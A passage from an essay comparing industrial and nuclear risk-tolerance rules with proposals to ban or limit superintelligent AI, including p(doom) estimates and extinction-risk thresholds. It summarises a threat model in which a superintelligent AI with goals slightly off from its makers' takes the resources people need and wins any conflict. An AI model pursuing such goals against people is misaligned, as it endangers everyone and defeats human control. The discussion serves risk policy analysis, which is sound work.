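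## Reading the limit as a prohibition

Hong Kong does not tolerate a chlorine store where accidents could kill 1,001 people more often than once in a billion years. If such strictness is right for 1,001 deaths, it seems even more justified for a million, so an activity that could kill millions should not go ahead at all. On this reading, the consequence ceiling is a prohibition, and an F-N curve for AI is unnecessary.

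The ceiling does not support an absolute prohibition, because it does not apply to accidents below the frequency floor. Anyone who wants a prohibition for AI must either keep some kind of floor or explain how to manage without one. Nuclear regulators have experience with this problem, because they try to rule out an outcome, usually a large release of radioactivity, and do not accept a low calculated frequency as sufficient.

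### Germany's rule for new reactors

In April 1994 the German parliament took up a bill on the use of coal in power stations that also amended the Atomic Energy Act (Deutscher Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 12/226*, 1994). The amendment added section 7(2a), which set an unusual condition for licensing new power reactors. Applicants already had to take precautions that practically excluded a severe accident. Under the new section, they also had to show that if one happened anyway, it would not require drastic measures, such as evacuation, to protect people outside the site.

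An owner cannot satisfy this rule by showing that an accident is rare. If Hong Kong had a similar rule for chlorine, the owner of a tank expected to rupture once in two billion years could not rely on that figure. The assessor would have to assume the rupture and show that the neighbours would not need to leave. The owner would then need a smaller tank, more distance from the neighbours, or a building that could hold the gas.

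Someone still has to decide which accidents applicants must assume. A large enough meteorite could break open any reactor building, so no reactor could qualify if applicants had to assume one. An accident must therefore be credible to go on the list, but once it is there, a low calculated frequency is not grounds for removing it.

No company built a power reactor under section 7(2a). The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (2001), a bill introduced by the governing parties to end commercial nuclear power, became law in 2002. It replaced the condition in section 7(2a) with a plain ban on licences for new commercial reactors. The drafters accepted that German plants were safe by international standards and that operators had taken the precautions the law required. Their reason for the ban was that nobody could completely exclude an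 accident with a large release. They cited a 1978 Constitutional Court ruling on a reactor at Kalkar, which held that the basic decision for or against nuclear energy belongs to the legislature.

Under the bill, each existing reactor instead received an allowance of electricity and lost its right to operate once it had produced that amount, although operators could transfer allowances, normally from older plants to newer ones. Parliament banned new reactors because of a possible disaster but accepted the same possibility at the old ones for a limited time. In a hypothetical example, if twenty reactors each had a 1 in a million chance of a large release per year and ran for ten more years, their combined chance would be 1 in 5,000. A phase-out limits the total risk by limiting the years of operation, but it does not treat the accident as intolerable at any frequency.

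### What a designer must show to "practically eliminate" an accident

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety standards require designers of nuclear plants to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could lead to an early or a large release of radioactivity. *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013), from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), defines an early release as one that would require emergency measures outside the plant but leave too little time to carry them out, and a large release as one that would require measures the authorities could not limit in area or time. The European Union's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, and the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety set the same aim for new plants, according to WENRA's *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs*.

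The designer first lists the possible accident sequences. The IAEA recommends doing this both by identifying the physical phenomena that could break the containment and by tracing the consequences of every fault that could melt the fuel. The designer then groups the results into a few types, such as a burst reactor vessel, an explosion of steam or hydrogen, a leak that bypasses the containment, or severe damage to used fuel in its storage pool. The designer may not overlook any item because it is unlikely. For each type, the designer must show either that the sequence is physically impossible or, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

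Regulators prefer proof that an accident is impossible. WENRA gives the example of a crane that can lift a load only five metres and so cannot drop it from ten. In many reactors, the nuclear reaction slows down by itself as the core heats up, which rules out some kinds of runaway. The IAEA does not accept a claim of impossibility that depends on an active component, such as a pump that has to start, or on an operator acting correctly.

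Few accidents meet that standard. No law of nature prevents a steel reactor vessel from cracking, and if the vessel bursts, the systems that cool and contain the core may be useless. The designer must then make an engineering case that the vessel will not burst, which a calculated frequency can support but not replace. The steel has to suit the task, contain as few defects as possible, and tolerate those it does contain. Engineers have to know how cracks grow in it. The plant needs leak detectors that run continuously while the system is under pressure, and inspections for as long as the vessel is in use.

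The main difference from Hong Kong's floor is that a reactor designer who meets a numerical target still has to add any further safety measure that is reasonably practicable, whereas an assessor in Hong Kong who reaches a total frequency below 1 in a billion per year has finished. WENRA also rules out claims of practical elimination that rest only on a cut-off probability. Where a designer relies on a frequency target, the IAEA, like Hong Kong, expects the frequencies of all the sequences to be added together before they are compared with it.

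Authorities must prepare for an emergency even when an accident is considered practically eliminated. Practical elimination is a demanding standard of proof, but the IAEA does not treat it as a guarantee.

### Where the numbers come back

Most countries combine these arguments with a frequency. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. The table gives some of the survey's criteria for reactor releases. Several refer to caesium-137, which can contaminate land for decades. One hundred terabecquerels is the amount in which 100 trillion atoms decay every second.

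| Country | Outcome | Yearly frequency per reactor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Objective |
| Canada, new plants | Over 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, or long-term relocation | 1 in 1 million | Objective |
| Finland, new plants | Over 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 | 1 in 2 million | Limit |
| India | Large early release, from internal faults at full power | 1 in 10 million | Limit |
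| Netherlands, new plants | Large early release | "Practically eliminated" | Limit |
| France, new plants | Unacceptable consequences, not defined | "Negligible" | Objective |

The numerical criteria for a large release are 100 to 10,000 times Hong Kong's floor of one in a billion a year. The comparison is loose, since a large release need not kill 1,000 people, but it shows that regulators can want to rule out an outcome and still set its frequency limit far above one in a billion. If 400 reactors each just met a criterion of 1 in a million a year, a large release could still occur about once every 2,500 years on average.

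Other regulators, including those of Germany, Belgium and Spain, have set no numerical criteria. They judge from the engineering whether an accident is unlikely enough. This makes them less prone to false precision than regulators who compare a calculated frequency with a cut-off, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether two plants were treated the same.

Gordon and colleagues also list a few criteria for deaths. Britain's nuclear regulator has two targets for accidents with 100 deaths, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year, the same frequencies as Hong Kong's two lines at that toll. The Dutch apply their slope −2 line to reactors as well as chemical plants. None of the criteria Gordon and colleagues collected is a ceiling on deaths. The countries most concerned to rule out a nuclear disaster have usually relied on rules about radioactivity leaving the plant.

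### Rejecting a risk outright and weighing it

After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel asked the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, a group of scientists, politicians, clergy and business leaders, whether Germany could justify nuclear power. Its members disagreed about how to think about a possible catastrophe. The commission's report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), sets out both positions and does not claim to have resolved the conflict.

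Some members rejected nuclear power categorically because they held that no one can weigh the damage from a nuclear disaster against other interests. They also based their argument partly on how engineers calculate accident probabilities. These calculations rest on assumptions, such as the maximum height of a tsunami, and the reactors at Fukushima met conditions they were not designed to withstand. These members therefore considered it unacceptable to dismiss whatever lies beyond the assumptions as "residual risk".

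They also argued that road and building safety improve because engineers study accidents. Society cannot accept nuclear disasters as a way to learn, so the safety case for the worst accident never gets a real test. Finally, if that improbable accident did occur, it would do harm that nobody has the authority to ask other people to bear.

Coal, biomass, hydropower, wind and solar power all carry some risk, so the other members asked which mix would do the least harm, considering both the size and the probability of the damage. The answer could differ between countries and over time. For Germany in 2011, they judged that renewable energy and better efficiency were less dangerous than reactors and could replace them.

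Both groups recommended closing the reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them, and within a decade. They could agree because Germany had alternatives, and the commission says that its ethical discussion presupposes them. Even the members who refused to weigh the risk of a nuclear disaster accepted years of further operation while the country built replacements. Their categorical rejection determined the direction of policy, with the closing date decided on practical grounds.

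The commission also agreed that a rational decision-maker need not compare risks by multiplying damage by probability, and that it is not unreasonable to treat one huge accident as worse than many small ones with the same total damage. This is enough to defend a criterion line with a slope steeper than −1, but it doesn't establish that probability is irrelevant. The commission also says that considering the probability of an accident is rational.

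### Mirror bacteria

Biologists made a recommendation closer to the AI case in December 2024. Like gloves, the molecules of life can be left- or right-handed. Proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a wide range of species.

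Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to make the organism. They extended the recommendation to bacteria with built-in safeguards, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, because a safeguard could fail or somebody could remove it. The IAEA refuses to accept active components in a proof of impossibility for a similar reason.

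They gave no yearly frequency and no floor like Hong Kong's. The standard of "compelling evidence" serves as the floor instead. For instance, the case for the ban would weaken if experiments showed that human immune cells readily recognise and destroy mirror-image material, even if no one calculated a probability. Researchers can do much of this work with isolated mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and some of which may be useful as drugs. The ban therefore does not stop researchers from gathering the evidence that might lift it.

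The recommendation has no legal force. Scientists continued the discussion in 2025, including at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. One difficulty is deciding where to stop, because many parts of a mirror cell would be useful on their own, and each makes the complete cell easier to build.

### Two cases for prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed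 safely and controllably and strong public support for developing it.

The signatories list concerns ranging from economic displacement and loss of freedom to human extinction, but they attach no probability or death toll to any of them. Someone could sign because a disaster seems likely, or because it would be so large that even a small chance is too much. The ban is based on a capability threshold, so a regulator could in principle apply it without estimating risk. But the regulator would need a test for when a system is about to cross the threshold, and someone would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. The statement is an open letter with no legal force, and it doesn't specify the test or who would judge the consensus.

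In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody can choose precisely what an AI system will end up pursuing, because developers train these systems instead of writing their goals in by hand. In their view, a system far more capable than people, with aims even slightly different from those its makers intended, would have reason to take the resources people need to live, and would win any conflict over them. Engineers usually solve such problems by trial and error, but here the first serious failure could leave nobody alive to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to supervise advanced computer chips and stop the race to build such systems.

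Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on their belief that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's would very probably cause human extinction. If they are right, the ceiling is unnecessary. A chlorine tank that engineers expected to rupture this year would fail any criterion line, however gentle its slope, and anyone comparing expected deaths would reject it too. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares mostly dispute the probability, and a rule about tolerable death tolls cannot settle that dispute.

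The prohibition reading matters more to someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, with odds of perhaps 1 in 10,000. They cannot argue from certainty, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, so they need a reason to forbid the activity based on the size of the harm.

### Which activities would the ban cover?

Almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to mass death. A translation program could garble a message between two nuclear powers, and a search engine could lead a murderer to a laboratory method. If any such possibility were enough to trigger a ban, bans would cover much of modern life. Jackson and Smith raised this difficulty for absolute limits under risk.

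Hong Kong uses a frequency floor to exclude remote possibilities, but applying one requires a frequency estimate, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes. The nuclear approach suggests a test that relies less on numbers. An assessor describes a specific sequence of events and asks what would stop it at each step. In the garbled message example, officials could check the wording with their own translators before ordering an attack. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for the same kind of detail from anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction.

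This test would clear most software quickly. Careful assessors could still disagree about some frontier models, such as those that might help a novice make a pathogen, because the evidence is incomplete. The Hong Kong fuel depot case shows the danger of relying on a list of foreseen causes. The court's remedy was to start from the record of past failures, but AI assessors have no such record because no AI catastrophe has happened.

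If evidence is missing, a project can go ahead when critics must show that the system is dangerous, but it stops when the developer must show that the system is safe. Reactor designers already have to prove safety. An AI developer held to the same rule could not prove a disaster impossible by pointing to filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, or a team ready to shut the system down, because all of these have to work at the right moment. The developer would need to show that the system lacks an ability the disaster requires, and capability tests cannot establish that.

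The alternative is to show with high confidence that the disaster is extremely unlikely. For a reactor vessel, engineers base that argument on decades of knowledge about how steel ages and cracks. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training affects a model's behavior in new situations. WENRA also expects the measures that justify practical elimination to stay in place throughout a plant's life. The developer of an open-weight model could not promise this for its safeguards, which RAND's team found easy to remove from such models.

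A developer might object that such a burden amounts to a ban, and for superintelligence it probably does at present. The same burden did not end nuclear reactor construction everywhere, because engineers changed the designs until they could meet it. They filled some containment buildings with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not explode, and built structures to catch and cool a melted core. But those engineers knew what a safe design had to achieve. Nobody yet knows whether an equivalent design for superintelligence exists, so a developer under this rule might wait a few years or forever.

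### The cost of waiting

Abstaining can also kill people, and Germany's nuclear phase-out is an example. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that coal and other fossil-fuel power stations had replaced much of the lost nuclear electricity, and that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply had warned that fossil fuels could not simply replace reactors. Its two camps had agreed on closure because they expected safer replacements, so if this estimate is right, the closures came too early by both camps' standards.

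For AI, the benefits of going ahead are as uncertain as the dangers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new system would save a million lives a year through better medicine and also has some chance of killing all 8 billion people. A ban saves more lives than it costs, on average, as long as

probability of the disaster × 8 billion > 1 million × years of delay.

| Probability that the system kills everyone | Expected deaths | Delay that would cost as many lives |
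|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 80 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 10 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 3 days |

The calculation counts only people alive now and assumes that the ban removes the danger completely. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay. But although the death toll is the same in every row, the case for waiting ranges from overwhelming to negligible. A supporter of prohibition who refuses to make this comparison has to explain why deaths from the delay matter less than deaths from the accident.

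One explanation is the Ethics Commission's argument that nobody has the authority to impose such a gamble on other people. However, the patients who would die waiting for a treatment have not agreed to the ban either. The argument is more convincing if exposing people to a new danger is morally different from failing to rescue them from an old one, and philosophers are divided on whether it is.

Under a conditional ban, society loses the benefits only until the condition is met. The *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a ban of this kind, and only on superintelligence. Medical research could continue with AI systems well short of that level, so many of the million lives a year in the example might not depend on the banned system.

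How long the delay lasts depends on whether anyone can collect the evidence while the ban is in force. Scientists can study the components of mirror bacteria without making a whole bacterium. They can also study AI systems weaker than a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a method that works on a weak system will still work on one that can outwit its makers. Opponents of nuclear power described the same problem about learning. If weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones, the condition for lifting the ban may be impossible to meet, which would make a seemingly temporary ban permanent.

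### Bans that not everyone obeys

When Hong Kong refuses a permit for a chlorine store, the people nearby are safe from that store, whatever other cities allow. A country that refuses to build a dangerous AI system gets no such protection if another country builds it. Nuclear power falls between the two. Germany closed its own reactors, but a large release in a neighbouring country could still reach it.

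A partial ban could even increase the risk. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The careful one would cause a disaster with a probability of 1% and the careless one with a probability of 5%, so the overall risk is 3%. If only the careful developer obeys the ban, the risk rises to 5%. The ban would still delay superintelligence somewhat, because one competitor has dropped out and the other may feel less hurried, and someone might use that time to find a safer method. Whether this outweighs the extra two percentage points of risk depends on how long the delay is and what people do with it.

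The objection has less force where few people want to break the rule. A mirror bacterium would be very hard to make, and it would threaten its makers along with everyone else, for little obvious gain. Superintelligence could bring great wealth and military power to whoever controlled it, and a developer who thinks the danger is small would have little reason to hold back. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They propose that governments count and inspect the specialised chips needed in large numbers to train the most advanced systems, and that states be willing to use force against a data centre that defies the treaty. But an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that kills millions.

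## Extending the line to millions and billions of deaths

Someone who finds a ban too blunt could drop the ceiling and extend the sloping line to any death toll. An AI system that might kill everyone would then be tolerable if the chance were small enough to fall below the line.

### Limits at a million and at eight billion deaths

The result depends on which line is extended. Hong Kong's upper line is 0.001/N, and the Dutch line is 0.001/N². Britain's HSE gives only one point for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A line with slope −1 through that point has C = 50/5,000 = 0.01. An authority could also keep Hong Kong's drop at 1,000 deaths and extend the line from the bottom of the drop, at 1 in a billion per year. With slope −1, that line is 10⁻⁶/N. The table also includes Hong Kong's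 rule as it stands, with the same floor for every toll above 1,000.

| Line | Formula | Yearly limit at 1 million deaths | Yearly limit at 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong's rule as it stands | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| British point, slope −1 | 0.01/N | 10⁻⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| Hong Kong's upper line, no ceiling | 0.001/N | 10⁻⁹ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |
| From the foot of Hong Kong's ceiling | 10⁻⁶/N | 10⁻¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
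| Dutch line | 0.001/N² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

The limits for a million deaths span seven powers of ten, and those for 8 billion span almost fourteen. Hong Kong's extended line would permit human extinction once in 8 trillion years, nearly 600 times the age of the universe. The Dutch line is 8 billion times stricter at that death toll.

Hong Kong's actual rule is the most lenient for the largest death tolls. Between 1,000 and a million deaths, the ceiling is stricter than the extended line would be. At a million deaths both allow the same frequency, and beyond that the ceiling allows more. If an activity had a yearly chance of 5 in 10 billion of killing everyone, an assessor who followed the rule literally would class the event as non-credible and leave it out. Yet the activity's expected deaths would be 4 per year, more than 500 times those of a site whose F-N curve followed Hong Kong's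 upper line up to 1,000 deaths.

A limit on individual risk is even weaker. If everyone dies in the same event, each person's yearly risk equals the frequency of the event. Hong Kong's individual limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would therefore, on its own, allow extinction at that frequency. That is 80,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per century.

### Kent, Tonn and Russell

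Physicists faced this problem before AI researchers did. Arthur Compton, who helped develop the atomic bomb, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later suggested that Compton had made the number up.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, tried to derive a limit from existing policy. He was responding to the physicists who had called the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider safe. Their bound on the risk of catastrophe, 2 in a billion per year, allows up to 120 expected deaths over ten years of operation, given the 6 billion people then alive. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people.

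For his own limit, Kent started from British rules on the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The radiation protection board required operators to keep the risk of serious harm from unlikely natural events below 1 in a million per year for the most exposed group. Such an event would typically kill fewer than ten people, so Kent took five as representative. Scaling by the number of deaths gives

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

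He concluded that the acceptable chance of extinction must be well below this. The scaling assumes that society should count the loss of N lives as at least N times as bad as the loss of one. The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" even to multiply the bound by the world's population. But someone who refuses to multiply needs another way to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a large chance of a small one.

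The choice of starting point is easier to criticize. The exposed group can include a few hundred people, and starting from 300 deaths instead of five would make the limit 60 times higher. The waste rule could also be read as a limit on individual risk, and it would then permit extinction once in a million years.

Kent also considered a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". Asteroids big enough to threaten human extinction strike at a rate of perhaps 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year, so some people involved in the collider decisions argued that an artificial risk below 1 in a billion would be acceptable. This is also Hong Kong's floor. Kent replied that natural dangers do not normally excuse avoidable ones. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. The asteroid risk is also not fixed, since engineers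 may be able to deflect an asteroid.

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derived numerical limits from three obligations to future generations rather than from an industrial standard. He named the obligations the Fairness, Unfinished Business and Maintaining Options criteria. All the limits were at or below 10⁻²⁰.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a far higher figure for AI. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasoned that if people accept a nuclear meltdown once in ten million years, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, he said the human race would accept a chance of roughly 1 in 100 million per year.

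Russell's figure makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less tolerable than a meltdown, so it is less strict than it sounds. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, a line with slope −1 through his starting point would put the limit for 8 billion deaths at 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 / (8 × 10⁹), or about 1 in 80 trillion per year. His range is 80,000 to 800,000 times more lenient. It is best read as a minimum requirement that hardly anyone could call excessive.

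### How far published estimates exceed the limits

Russell said that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, or about 10% over a century. Researchers and executives have given many such estimates, often called p(doom), but they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

The interview with Russell defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity, and quotes 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes a more precise 2023 estimate by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that time. Much of the difference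 between the two figures represents losses other than deaths, which an F-N curve leaves out.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also reports lower figures. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, gave 0.38%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave less than 0.01%.

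The table compares these estimates with two of the limits for 8 billion deaths. It converts each probability to a yearly frequency, using Christiano's ten years for his estimate and 75 years for the others. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Estimate | Probability | Approximate yearly frequency | Orders of magnitude above Hong Kong's rule as it stands | Orders of magnitude above its extended line |
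|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, most humans die | 20% | 1 in 45 | 7 | 11 |
| Amodei, catastrophic harm | 25% | 1 in 260 | 7 | 10 |
| Pichai, catastrophic harm | 10% | 1 in 710 | 6 | 10 |
| Metaculus, AI's share | 3% | 1 in 2,500 | 6 | 10 |
| Superforecasters, p(doom) | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 9 |
| LeCun, p(doom) | Below 0.01% | Below 1 in 750,000 | At most 3 | At most 7 |

Each of these numbers deserves little trust on its own. Jan Leike, who once co-led a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling very capable AI, said only that his was probably between 10% and 90%. Growiec and Prettner took most of their figures from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The figures in the publicity for a book that predicts extinction are not a neutral collection either. Metaculus forecasts may instead be biased toward low estimates, because forecasters who wrongly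 predict survival would not be alive to lose points.

Even so, the gaps are so large that the choice of line hardly affects the result. Under any of the first five estimates, AI exceeds every limit in the earlier table by a factor of at least tens of thousands. Only LeCun's estimate could pass, because it has no lower end. The higher estimates can be judged without a diagram. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

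### Lines drawn for local accidents

The extended line is more informative for someone who thinks the danger is tiny, but extending it this far is weakly supported. Hong Kong's upper line covers death tolls from 1 to 1,000, which is three powers of ten, and continuing it to 8 billion adds almost seven more.

A small disagreement about the slope matters more the further the line is extended. Changing the slope from −1 to −1.1 would halve the limit at 1,000 deaths, a difference few planners would notice, but would cut it tenfold at 8 billion. Regulators have no experience with accidents of that size to help them choose the right slope.

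Engineers also wrote these criteria for accidents that leave the rest of society able to respond. After an explosion at a gas depot, hospitals in other districts treat the injured, insurers and courts compensate families, and investigators find out what went wrong. A disaster with a million deaths would strain all of this, though other countries could still help. After extinction, there would be nobody to compensate or to learn from the mistake. This suggests setting the limit lower than a count of deaths alone would, but the industrial line gives no basis for deciding how much lower.

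The size of an activity is a reason to set a more lenient limit for larger ones. An accident exactly on Hong Kong's upper line contributes 0.001 expected deaths per year, or £1,000 a year at HSE's valuation, whether it kills ten people or 8 billion. A city might refuse a single chlorine store for slightly exceeding this figure, because it can put the store somewhere else. It would be strange to refuse a technology used worldwide on the same grounds.

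A regulator could treat the AI industry as equivalent to many installations and raise its limit. Counting it as 10,000 installations would raise the limit at 8 billion deaths from 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which is close to Hong Kong's floor and the strict end of Russell's range. The original diagram gives no basis for judging whether 10,000 is the right number.

### Frequencies nobody can check

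No accident record could confirm a frequency of 1 in 8 trillion per year, and the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far greater than the calculated frequency. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a 1 in a million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the possible result is a global catastrophe.

Besides the bounds they derived from the survival of the Moon and stars, physicists had theoretical reasons to think a collider catastrophe impossible. Kent stressed that the bounds were not estimates and that the true risk might be exactly zero. If the theory is sound, the collider meets any limit, including the Dutch one. AI developers have no such theory and would have to rely on an estimate.

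Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, found that no published estimate of a high extinction risk was based on a rigorous method. One reason, according to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, is that extinction has no precedent and would probably arise from the interaction of social, environmental and economic systems that are hard to model.

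When estimates are poor, it is easier to show that a system fails a limit of 1 in 8 trillion than to show that it passes. A critic only needs good reason to think that the chance of disaster is above, say, 1 in a million. A developer would have to rule out every route to disaster with more confidence than any test can provide. The extended line therefore works much like a prohibition, even though it formally permits any system that is safe enough.

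Kent considered the complaint that such strict limits would stop progress. He answered that regulators already use limits of 1 in a million, and that careful research can often lower the bound for a specific danger by many orders of magnitude. He added that society would have to reconsider the policy if it became clear that nobody could apply it consistently. His answer suits a collider better than it suits AI, because a collider poses a well-defined question that a few more years of theory could settle.

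Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a more modest use for such limits, which would inform decisions without settling them. They accept that a risk threshold is the more principled standard, but warn that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable and that a strict numerical rule would reward developers for producing artificially low estimates. They would have a company choose a tolerable level of risk, identify the capabilities that could push a model above it, and then make most of its decisions by testing for those capabilities. This approach is workable at 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in 8 trillion almost any capability involved in a conceivable route to extinction would cross the threshold.

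### People who would never be born

If only the number of deaths matters, killing all 8 billion people is slightly worse than killing 7.9 billion. Kent asks readers whether extinction would be *far* worse, provided that the survivors in the second case still had a habitable planet. Anyone who answers yes puts a high value on future generations, because the number of immediate deaths is almost the same.

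His rough estimate of what extinction would cost assumes a steady population of 10 billion, lives of 100 years, and a billion more years on Earth:

10¹⁰ / 100 × 10⁹ = 10¹⁷ lives.

This is about ten million times the number of people alive, so his limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. At 10¹⁷ deaths, Hong Kong's upper line gives 10⁻²⁰. Tonn's figure is also 10⁻²⁰. The match is a coincidence, but both results come from assuming that people today have obligations to people in the distant future.

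Kent admits that counting people who would never be born is controversial. They are not victims in the way that the neighbours of a chlorine store are, and it is unclear who suffers the loss. Readers who reject Kent's argument may still accept the one in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which counts extinction as worse than all the individual deaths combined because it would also end human history and heritage.

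The British radiation rules that Kent used protect future people at least as well as people alive now. But they protect from harm people who will exist whether or not a waste store leaks. Safety regulators have not had to decide whether they have a different duty, to make sure that future people exist at all.

### The risk a planner would accept for growth

None of these limits accounts for what people gain from the dangerous activity. Kent partly concedes this, since a discovery at a collider might one day save many lives. Growiec and Prettner make the gain central to their analysis. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures for all of humanity. Consumption grows at 1.75% a year without advanced AI in charge of the economy. If AI is in charge, consumption might grow at 30% a year, but the AI might also pursue goals that lead to human extinction.

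The planner adds up the value of consumption over all future years and gives later years less weight. The value of consumption C in any one year is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where C is measured in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and extinction counts as zero. The number θ sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If θ is 1 or less, more wealth can always add a worthwhile amount. If θ is above 1, value can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner think that values above 1 fit most evidence about how people behave.

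Suppose the AI either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or works perfectly. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) times the value of the rich future equals the value of the ordinary one. The table shows the highest p the planner accepts if the weight on future years falls 3% a year. The last column shows the same limit for a world where people start at 50 times the survival minimum.

| θ | Tolerated chance of extinction in the published model | Tolerated chance if consumption starts at 50 times the minimum |
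|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 | 1.1% |

Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic, so they conclude that nobody should build such an AI unless the chance of doom is below 0.28%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would be too high, although the comparison is loose because their figure includes futures in which AI never takes over. The planner would accept far more risk than any criterion line allows. A 0.28% chance of 8 billion deaths amounts to 22 million expected deaths. Even spread over a million years, that chance would be almost three times Hong Kong's floor.

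The last column shows that the 0.28% depends heavily on the assumed starting consumption. The published results match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the survival minimum, as if a person on $47,000 a year could survive on $1. With θ at 1.5, such a person has 99.5% of the highest value that wealth could bring, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from the gamble. At 50 times the minimum, the person has 86% of that value, and the planner accepts a risk about 30 times higher. Growiec and Prettner tested many values for growth, patience and θ, but kept starting consumption fixed in their tables.

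Caring more about the future makes Kent and Tonn more cautious, but its effect on this planner depends on θ. With θ at 1, a planner who discounts the future by 0.2% a year would accept an 88% chance of immediate extinction, compared with 34% for one who discounts it by 5%, because the more patient planner puts more weight on the centuries of wealth that would follow success. With θ at 1.5, patience lowers the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. With θ at 1.5 and the standard 3% discount rate, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over, when a year of human life would count for about 1/360 as much as a year today. Kent, who values future lives as much as present ones, could not accept this.

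The model leaves out some benefits, such as the lives AI might save by curing diseases, and Growiec and Prettner agree that counting those lives would make the gamble more attractive. But they warn that in practice the decision may fall to a few company heads or political leaders who are unusually willing to risk everyone's survival.

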